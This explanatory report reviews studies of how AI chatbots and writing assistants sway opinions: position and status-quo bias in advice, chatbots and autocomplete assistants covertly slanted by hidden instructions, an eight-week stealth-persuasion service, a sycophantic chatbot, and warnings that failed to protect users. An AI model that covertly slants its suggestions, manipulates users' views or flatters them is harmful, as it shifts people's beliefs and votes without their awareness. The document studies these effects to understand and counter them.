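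The pattern resembles the one in New Hampshire's elections, where ballot order mattered most when voters had little other information. The advantage of being listed first is also fairly easy to overcome in some models. When two products differed only in price, raising the first one's price by at most 3.2% cancelled its advantage in the models that were highly sensitive to price. In those models, position mostly matters when the options are nearly tied. GPT-4o mini required a 14% increase.

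Alternating the order removes the bias from an average but can also conceal it. A model that always picks the first option will choose each product exactly half the time, which looks like indifference. In Potter and colleagues' study, the version of Llama-3-70B without the later training chose Trump 15 times in 100, and only when his name came first. Since they listed him first in half of the trials, his support was 30% in one order and zero in the other.

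Longer lists make the problem worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models, most of them with openly available weights, questions with between 5 and 160 possible answers, only one of them correct. As the lists grew, the models increasingly favored early answers and found the correct answer less often when it came late. Adding irrelevant text without adding options did not produce the same decline, so the length of the input cannot fully explain it. Running the question several times in shuffled orders and combining the results raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points at 160 options, but took more computing. A chatbot that lists many parties in a single pass does not make this correction.

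Position bias is unlikely to be the main cause of the Dutch results. On its own, it would favour the same party whatever the voter's views, but the chatbots gave different parties to left-wing and right-wing profiles. Position bias could still have helped decide between parties with similar programmes.

### Existing policies and new ones

When a voter asks about a policy instead of a party, the chatbot's answer can depend on whether the policy is already in force. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with dilemmas about climate policy. In one, a political staffer asked whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advised against it. When the staffer instead asked whether to repeal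 an existing rule with the same trade-off, the chatbot advised keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics, three kinds of user and two phrasings. For each scenario they tried 100 sizes of trade-off, from 1% to 100%, and described the policy as new in one version and already in force in the other. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to each of six chatbots and collected 28,800 answers. A separate AI model sorted the answers, and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

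On average, the chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% when it was new. The study's main result is that the odds were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The two averages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, calculated as (0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66). The larger figure probably comes from comparing each scenario with its own counterpart. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

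A preference for existing policies can be reasonable, since repealing a rule is disruptive and a rule in force may have survived scrutiny that a proposal has not yet faced. But the prompts gave the chatbots no such information, and a gap of 36 points is large for a difference the user may not have thought about. Someone who asks "Should we keep the main street closed to cars?" may get different advice from a neighbour who asks "Should we close the main street to cars?"

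The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or advice on home heating. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative. A driver who already owns a charger also has a good reason to buy another electric car.

### Whether people follow the advice

Two experiments on models available in 2024 tested whether a politically slanted chatbot changes its users' views. Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or unmodified version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nobody told the participants that the chatbot might be slanted.

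In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with the chatbot and then gave their opinions again on a seven-point scale. One was a cause that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and the other was one that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% of their opening messages just asked what the topic was.

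On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked to the conservative version became more favourable than those who talked to the unmodified one. The conservative version multiplied the odds of a larger shift in its direction by about 2.7 (coefficient 0.98). Each group had only about 50 people, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1.3 to 5.4. The liberal version pushed both Democrats and Republicans the other way. On the liberal topics, the conservative version moved both parties in its direction, with the odds of a larger shift about four times as high, while the liberal version had no detectable extra effect. Fisher and colleagues think this is because the unmodified chatbot had itself made the control group more favourable to those topics.

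In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a budget, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. Between their first and final budgets, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, and cut public safety by 6.6. Most of these shifts also differed significantly from the control group's.

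Fisher and colleagues then examined how the chatbots had argued. Using GPT-4 to label the conversations, they found no significant difference between the three versions in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority. The versions did emphasise different aspects of the budget, with the conservative one, for instance, talking more about security. Much of the chatbots' influence may therefore have come from what they emphasised. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the hidden instructions changed everything the chatbot wrote, and nearly half of the participants in the budget task asked for its opinion. That makes the budget result closer to an effect of open advice than of an unnoticed change in presentation.

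About 54% of the people given a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them from being influenced. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Before Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered American voters. They had 695 of them discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges, without instructing the chatbots to take a side. The other 240 wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot. Before and after these tasks, participants divided 100 points between the candidates according to how strongly they leaned towards each.

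Among people who talked to a chatbot, average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points out of 100, and his lead in a simulated vote rose from 0.7% to 4.6%. The simulated vote is the less reliable measure, though it has attracted more attention. It counts anyone above 50 points as a full vote, so an undecided person who moves to 51 counts as much as one who moves to 100. It also leaves out the control group. Compared with that group, the chatbots raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. This effect is small, but conventional campaigning in presidential elections often has no detectable effect.

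The effect was concentrated among people who didn't already support Biden. Support for Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6 points among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among neutral participants, but stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. More slanted models did not reliably have more influence. Llama 3 favoured Biden the most and had the largest effect on neutral participants, but it moved Trump supporters by less than a point. GPT-4 Turbo, the least slanted model, moved them by more than three points.

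One explanation is that people discount a chatbot that obviously disagrees with them. Some of the Trump supporters complained about the chatbot's politics and ended up more committed to Trump. Those whose support held steady or grew also ended up with a lower opinion of AI. This evidence is only suggestive because the groups compared were small.

However, *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* describes four preregistered studies with 2,061 people, who were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when the source was an AI than when it was a human. They saw the AI as less biased and less intent on persuading them. This is compatible with the earlier finding if people start out trusting a chatbot to be impartial and lose that trust once its slant becomes obvious. If so, a mild slant could influence opponents more than a strong one, as the results for GPT-4 Turbo and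 Llama 3 hint.

Both experiments show that ordinary conversation with a slanted chatbot can change political opinions, but neither tested the effect of an answer's order alone, and both measured opinions immediately afterwards. The models are also several generations old, so the effect today could be larger or smaller.

The effect on an election also depends on how many voters ask. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that 5% of people in the Netherlands use chatbots for news, as do 11% of those aged 18 to 34. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people might ask a chatbot whom to vote for, because they measure news use. If 5% of an electorate asked and each person moved by 2 points, as in Potter and colleagues' experiment, average support across all voters would change by 0.1 points. But people who seek out a chatbot's advice may be easier to influence than recruited volunteers.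 In the same experiment, participants who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, compared with 1.0 among those who did not trust it.

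## A writing assistant that took sides on social media

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a writing assistant can change people's opinions by suggesting how to finish their sentences, an effect they named latent persuasion. People who accept these suggestions are usually just trying to finish a sentence, whereas people who ask a chatbot about an election know they are getting information or advice.

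Unlike ordinary persuasion, latent persuasion doesn't need a persuader who composes a message for an audience. It can also spread beyond the user, because other people read what the user writes. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" but like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

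### How the assistants worked

The researchers built a mock Reddit discussion page and asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write without help, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that opposed it. About a second and a half after a writer paused, the assistant began to show a suggestion of at least two sentences in grey text, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, request a different suggestion or keep typing.

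Both assistants used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The model continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers slanted it by adding an instruction, hidden from writers, at the start of each draft. It told the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This worked until a writer argued strongly for the other side, and then the suggestions followed the writer's argument. The researchers therefore added a second instruction, just before the writer's latest sentence, to continue the essay with one sentence in the assigned direction. Placing this reminder so close to the end of the draft kept the suggestions on the assigned side even when the writer had argued the opposite.

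Most of the assistant's suggestions, but not all, supported the intended side. In a sample, 86% of the suggested full sentences did, as did 62% of the suggested endings for sentences the writer had begun.

The need for a second instruction suggests that ordinary assistants may have less influence on people with firm views. If an assistant's slant is accidental, nothing restores it once a writer has taken a side, so it probably matters most at the start of a text or when the writer is undecided.

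### What people wrote

A separate group of 500 people judged the 9,223 sentences in the posts. The control group argued that social media is good for society in 28% of their sentences, compared with 45% for people whose assistant favoured social media. The control group argued that it is bad in 36% of their sentences, compared with 53% for people whose assistant opposed it.

With the favourable assistant, 45% of sentences called social media good, compared with 28% without an assistant. The share rose by a factor of 1.6, and the odds rose by a factor of 2.1, from 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. Jakesch and colleagues are referring to odds when they describe people with an assistant as about twice as likely to argue for its side. Waldron reports that people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, but the judges rated sentences, not paragraphs. When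 the researchers scored each sentence as −1 for bad, 1 for good and 0 for anything else, each assistant shifted the average by about 0.29, or d = 0.5.

Much of this shift may consist of the assistants' own words. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences alone, wrote about 25% jointly with it and accepted 11.5% whole. Suppose the sentences they wrote alone called social media good as often as the control group's did, and the rest matched the sampled suggestions. The share of favourable sentences would then be:

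0.63 × 28% + 0.25 × 62% + 0.115 × 86% = 43%

That is close to the 45% in the actual posts. The same calculation for the critical assistant gives 48%, compared with an actual 53%. Both estimates are rough, because writers chose which suggestions to accept and the figures combine both assistants. But they mean that the posts alone are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

### What people said they believed

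The better evidence comes from a survey after the writing task, in which participants answered "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" without any suggestions on the screen. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22) and 26% of those who had used the critical one (d = 0.19). These effects are less than half the size of the effect on the posts.

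The experiment had no neutral assistant, but getting writing help is unlikely to explain these shifts alone, because the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions by similar amounts. The gap between the two groups of users was 19 percentage points.

### Whether people were just saving time

Online participants get paid for finishing, so they might accept any reasonable text the assistant suggests to finish sooner. This could explain why their posts changed, but it wouldn't by itself explain why their survey answers changed too.

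Most people also did more than accept the assistant's suggestions. About a quarter of those with an assistant accepted nothing from it, while a tenth took more than 75% of their post from it. The average post shifted most, by 0.38, among people who finished in under 160 seconds. Among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences, it still shifted by 0.20 (d = 0.34). The researchers didn't control how long people took, and some may have written slowly because they were ignoring the suggestions, so comparing fast and slow writers doesn't isolate the effect of haste. But the shift among slower writers means that haste can't explain the whole effect.

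Using an assistant didn't save much time anyway. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions and interviewed 19 new participants who used a similar assistant. The assistants in the original sessions supplied about 31% of the text but saved only about 7.5% of the time. People spent much of the time they might have saved reading suggestions and deciding whether to use them. Several interviewees found this easier than thinking of sentences themselves, so convenience probably did play a role, but more by saving effort than by saving time.

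### How few people noticed

Jakesch and colleagues asked people whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's slant disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. Even in the second group, 52% called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and 66% considered the assistant knowledgeable. Few thought it had inspired or changed their argument (34% of those who shared its slant and 20% of those who didn't).

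The wording of the question may have hidden some people's awareness that the suggestions were one-sided. The question combined "balanced" and "reasonable", so a person who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible could reasonably have agreed.

The comparison between 10% and 30% has another weakness. The researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end of the study, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made people stick to it. By then the assistants had shifted people's recollections of those opinions by 14% of a standard deviation. Someone persuaded by the suggestions might remember having agreed all along, and would then count among the people whose view matched the slant. If such people noticed little, the true gap in awareness is smaller than it looks. The main survey result doesn't have this problem, because it compares randomly assigned groups without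 using earlier opinions.

### How suggestions might change opinions

The researchers consider three explanations: the suggestions gave people new information, put social pressure on them or changed how they behaved while forming an opinion.

The researchers doubt that new information fully explains the assistant's influence. If good arguments had gradually convinced people, the posts should have moved further towards the assistant's side as they went on, but the shift was there from the first sentence and stayed about the same size. However, the posts included the assistant's text from the start, so they don't reliably show when anyone's opinion changed. The researchers also cite people's lack of awareness of the slant, but a person can learn a true fact from a slanted source without noticing the slant. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees would not have thought of misinformation or hate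 speech without the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". New information is therefore still a plausible part of the explanation.

The evidence for social pressure is weaker. Under this explanation, people go along with an assistant as they would with a person whose approval they want. Most participants thought the assistant had expertise, but people can trust an expert's information without wanting to please the expert. The researchers presented the assistant as a tool, without a name or personality, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it.

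Jakesch and colleagues find changed behaviour a more convincing explanation for the shift in writers' views. A suggestion interrupts writers' thinking and leads them to consider a particular argument and sometimes to present it as their own. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly by observing what they do. Someone who has just posted three sentences praising social media may therefore conclude that they like it.

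In support of this, the researchers note that the assistants strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions. But people who already agreed with an assistant also accepted more of its suggestions, taking 15% of their sentences entirely from it, compared with 8% among those who disagreed. The correlation could therefore partly reflect people's original opinions.

Better evidence that writing can change opinions comes from experiments without AI. In a replication across many laboratories, students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees were more likely to change their attitude than students who wrote a neutral essay, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. It is less clear why their attitudes changed. According to the theory described in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance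 Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, acting against one's attitude causes discomfort, which people usually relieve by changing the attitude. An earlier experiment had found more change among students who were free to refuse to write the essay, but the replication did not. The students in the replication also knew which side they were arguing for, unlike most of the people who used the writing assistants.

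Bhat and colleagues suggest that writers persuade themselves. Their interviewees often accepted a general claim and then supported it with their own experience, and people tend to find their own arguments more convincing than someone else's. The session records fit this account, since the odds that people wrote about a topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high when they saw at least one suggestion on it. But suggestions continue whatever the writer has typed, so someone already writing about addiction would see more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal.

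The 2023 experiment can't separate the effect of reading the assistant's suggestions from the effect of writing, because everyone with an assistant did both. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports that in a later experiment, the interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions read as static text. Reading the arguments is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

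### Limits of the experiment

The published experiment covered only one topic, which the researchers chose because people held mixed views on it and were willing to discuss it. They acknowledge that the result might not extend to issues on which people have entrenched opinions. Waldron reports that they repeated the experiment on a different topic and the assistants swayed participants again, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to the topic of social media.

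The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, and they expect most real assistants to be less slanted. But they say the experiment could also understate the danger, because participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while millions of people may use the same model for years. What those people write then reaches other readers and may end up in the training data of later models.

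This reply is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test whether influence builds up with use. Bhat and colleagues' interviews suggest that either is possible. Two people came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting sentences without reading them to the end, while three others found it a constant intrusion. The length of the suggestions may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which longer suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed more, so a phone keyboard that offers single words may have less effect than an assistant that offers two sentences.

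A demand effect is also possible, meaning that participants guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly. To reduce this risk, the researchers didn't ask the main survey question straight after the writing task. When they asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. For those people alone to produce an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations, they would have had to move by an average of 0.2 / 0.14 = 1.4 standard deviations, which is implausible. Participants may also have wanted their survey answers to match the post they had just published in front of the researchers, and this is harder to rule out.

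Nobody measured how long the change lasted, though Jakesch and colleagues call it "likely transient" in their discussion of the study's ethics. Rahman and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot that took no side changed which values people prioritized, but the change had almost disappeared by the next task. They also cite an experiment in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so for two weeks. Jakesch and colleagues later sent participants an explanation of the study, which 1,469 people completed, so a follow-up survey of the same people would also have measured the effect of the explanation.

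## Whether warnings protect writers from a slanted assistant

Few people in the 2023 experiment noticed that the writing assistants were slanted. Several of the same researchers later tested whether warning users about the slant would protect them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The assistants again moved opinions towards their own side, and warning people before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

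### The two experiments

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the purpose harder to guess.

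People who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group did, on a 1-to-5 scale. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the effect would be nearly d = 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for the 2023 assistants.

The fixed list of arguments shifted people's views less than the assistant did, so learning the arguments in advance can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant worked partly by leading people to put slanted views into their own writing.

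That conclusion is plausible, but the two groups differed in more than what they wrote. People with the list saw all the arguments at once, before they needed any, and could skim them, while the assistant showed one argument at a time, next to the cursor, when people had paused to think of something to say. The assistant may therefore have made people more likely to read each argument, as a high rank does for a search result. Showing people the same suggestions at the same moments, without letting them accept any, would have been a closer comparison.

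In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,097 people to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant started an essay with "In my view", the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

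The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, before the assistant could affect how people remembered them, as it had in 2023. The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted towards the view it favoured, while the control group's did not shift.

Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The question about the suggestions was as ambiguous as in 2023, so the proportion who missed the slant may be lower.

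### How firmly the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers told some users before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of them, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the early warning to work, because similar warnings have helped against misinformation.

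A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain this result. People who have just learned that an assistant was biased can easily guess that they should resist it, so wanting to please would have made the warnings look more effective than they were. The later explanation also came too late to change what people wrote, and people can keep a conclusion after learning how they reached it. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants mostly kept their choices after learning how a chatbot had steered them.

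However, failing to find a reduction doesn't prove that there was none. Suppose the 1,097 participants formed four equal groups of about 274: no assistant, an assistant without a warning, a warning before writing and an explanation after it. Suppose also that unwarned users shifted by 0.45 points, that answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points and that earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8. Apart from the total number of people, these figures are assumptions. The 95% margin of error on the difference between warned and unwarned users would then be:

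1.96 × 1.2 × √(1 − 0.8²) × √(2 / 274) = 0.12 points

So even if the experiment had measured the same shift in the warned and unwarned groups, the warning could still have removed 0.12 points, or about a quarter of the shift. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the warning removed at least about 38% of the shift.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that these warnings did not remove most of the influence, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither warning "made any dent", but also that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" its influence, which is the safer description.

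### Warnings about chatbots

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds on a political topic. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives of their own and may emphasise one side of an issue. Those who read the warning changed their opinions 48% less (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

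The warning may have reduced the change in opinions by less than half, though. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points on a 100-point scale, opinions moved by 8.42 points on average without a warning, and the warning reduced the change by 2.06 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations weight the studies and topics differently, and the 8.42-point average is very uncertain.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that warning people about political bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (16% to 40%) among 2,144 Americans. Their strongest warning told participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. People who read it wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, which suggests that the warning worked by making them push back.

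Warning people also made the chatbot less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. Among people who held their misconception strongly, 34.4% of the unwarned group abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. People who trust a chatbot less because of its supposed politics may reject its accurate statements along with its slanted ones.

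Warnings may help less with a writing assistant than with a chatbot because a chatbot makes claims the user can dispute, while a writing assistant offers to finish the user's own sentence. But none of these experiments gave the same warning to users of both kinds of system. The writing experiment could also have missed a reduction of 28%, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the slanted suggestions. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner that stayed above the conversation and warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when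 they were wrong.

The banner made people trust the chatbot's morals less (d = −0.18), but did not significantly change how strongly they believed they were in the right (d = −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and the interval includes larger reductions than that, so the second result is inconclusive. There is stronger evidence that a sterner banner, which also mentioned harm to relationships, failed. It did not make people more willing to repair the conflict, and its confidence interval ruled out an improvement above 0.09.

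Everyone in the experiment used the flattering chatbot, so the results can't show what share of its influence a banner removed. A reduction of 0.08 would be 40% of a total influence of 0.2, but only 10% of a total influence of 0.8.

### Making writers more careful

Another approach is to make people rely less on the assistant's text. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Some first saw a chart of the AI's answers to questions about family, religion, politics and other values. In their essays, 24% of the text came from the AI, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart.

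This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two other versions, which asked people about their own values before showing them the chart, did not significantly reduce the AI's share. The statistical test also treated each person's two essays as if different people had written them, which overstates the certainty of the result. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a small think-aloud trial, participants used the display partly to decide when to paraphrase. Paraphrasing makes the text look less like the AI's but can leave the argument unchanged. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues described such editing as "the same ideas, but just written differently".

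### People who accepted nothing

Using less of the assistant's text protects people only if the influence depends on accepting it. In the first of the 2026 writing experiments, about 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among them. Williams-Ceci's statement in the same article, that attitudes shifted "even including" people who accepted nothing, is less clear. It could describe an average over everyone, which can rise even if those people didn't change. If the overall shift was 0.45 points and 30% of users did not move, the other 70% would have had to move by an average of 0.45 / 0.7 = 0.64 points, which is quite possible.

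A separate result for people who accepted nothing would still be hard to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant, but users chose whether to accept its suggestions. Those who refused may have had firmer opinions, typed faster or enjoyed writing more. The control group contains similar people, but researchers can't identify them because they had no suggestions to refuse.

Suppose the control group's average support for testing is 3.0, and the people who would refuse every suggestion would have averaged 3.4 without an assistant. Comparing them with the whole control group would then show a shift of 0.4 points even if the assistant had no effect on them. If they would instead have averaged 2.6 and the assistant raised them to 2.9, they would appear 0.1 points less favourable than the control group, although they had moved 0.3 points towards the assistant's side.

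The second case is more likely, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If so, a simple comparison would tend to hide influence on people who accepted nothing, and a shift found among them would be stronger evidence of influence. In the second 2026 experiment, researchers can check this better by matching people who accepted nothing with control group members who held the same opinion weeks earlier. Matching would still leave unmeasured differences, such as how confident people were in their opinions.

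Bhat and colleagues' study also suggests that people can respond to suggestions without accepting them. For each suggestion people saw on a topic, they wrote roughly two more words of their own on that topic. Two interviewees rejected suggestions they disagreed with and then wrote rebuttals. An assistant can therefore affect what people write about even when they reject its suggestions, but someone who spends an essay rebutting it may end up further from its position.

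### Three explanations for the shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause, and named three candidates. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written against one's own opinion. The second is self-perception, in which writers infer their opinion from their own essay without feeling any discomfort. The third is biased scanning, in which writing with one-sided suggestions brings one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when writers give their opinion in the survey.

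All three can produce a shift towards the assistant's position, but they lead to different predictions about who shifts and how to prevent it.

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should reduce the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | People whose essay contradicts their earlier opinion | Having no choice about what to write, or something else to blame for the discomfort |
| Self-perception | People whose earlier opinion was weak or unclear | A reason to think the essay doesn't reflect their own views |
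| Biased scanning | People who thought most about the one-sided arguments | Thinking of arguments for the other side |

The warnings' failure fits biased scanning best. Someone who learns that the assistant was biased can blame it for the essay, which should weaken both dissonance and self-perception, but the arguments remain in the person's mind. A shift among people who accepted no suggestions would also fit biased scanning, since they still read them. Neither point is decisive. Many of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees felt fully in control because they could reject any suggestion, and such a person might still treat the essay as their own after a warning.

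A larger experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would record opinions weeks in advance, then randomly assign people to one of four conditions: a slanted assistant, the same assistant with the accept key switched off, an instruction to copy out a slanted essay, or no help. Just before the final survey, half of each group would list reasons for the side the assistant opposed.

If biased scanning is the main cause, people who can't accept suggestions should also shift their views, and so should people who copy the essay while thinking about what it says. Listing opposing reasons should then undo much of the shift. If dissonance or self-perception is the main cause, copying the essay on instruction should have little effect, because people didn't choose the words and have no reason to treat them as their own opinion.

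To distinguish dissonance from self-perception, the researchers could also tell some users of the ordinary assistant that the screen's flicker might make them uneasy. If dissonance causes the change in opinion, these users should shift less, because people who blame their discomfort on the screen have less need to change their minds. If self-perception causes it, being told about the flicker should make no difference. The experiment would need several thousand people, because it depends on differences between effects that are already small.

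If biased scanning is responsible, an assistant could ask writers for a reason on the other side before they finish, which might work better than a general warning. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, which might help for the same reason.

### Repeated use and lasting effects

The 2026 writing experiments measured opinions soon after a single essay, so they can't show what happens over months of use. The closest evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), for which the researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

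The slanted version of the chatbot moved opinions on basic income by only 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. One reason is that 40% of the people with the slanted version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the chatbot influenced only the other 60%, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of open argument. Passing mentions seem to have only weakly persuaded even those who saw them.

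A slanted writing assistant doesn't have to introduce a topic, since the user has already chosen one. But most people rarely write about fracking or the death penalty. Because the experiments made every participant write about such topics, they probably overstate the average effect on users over a typical few weeks.

In a separate test, Velez and colleagues also found that some shifts last. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. If shifts from writing assistants fade as slowly, someone who writes about the same issue every week could be influenced again before the previous effect has worn off.

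## How suggestions change what people write

A writing assistant can change what a person publishes even if the person's opinions stay the same. Suppose someone supports closing the main street but worries about deliveries, and posts an AI-written paragraph that leaves out this worry. Neighbours will overestimate the person's support for the closure. The assistant may also shift the person's opinion, as in the experiments on social media and standardised testing, but readers can get the wrong impression either way.

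### How readers see the writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had the same people express the same opinions with and without AI. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. The writer could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

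A separate group of 10,017 people read the 10,008 paragraphs and rated the texts and their writers on 29 attributes. They were not told that AI had written any of the paragraphs. Each writer supplied both their own paragraph and the AI's version, so differences between people who like using AI and people who don't cannot explain the results. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would be unlikely to publish the AI's version. Including those cases did not change the conclusions.

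| Readers' impression | Average change with AI, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |
| Writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |

Readers also saw people who wrote with AI as more privileged. The odds of readers placing a writer at a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI as without it, and the odds of their thinking the writer was a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. All three models had similar effects on readers' impressions.

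A 4.5-point shift in extremity would hardly matter in one person's post. But many people's posts shift in the same direction, so a reader who sees hundreds of AI-assisted posts could come to think the public is more divided than it is.

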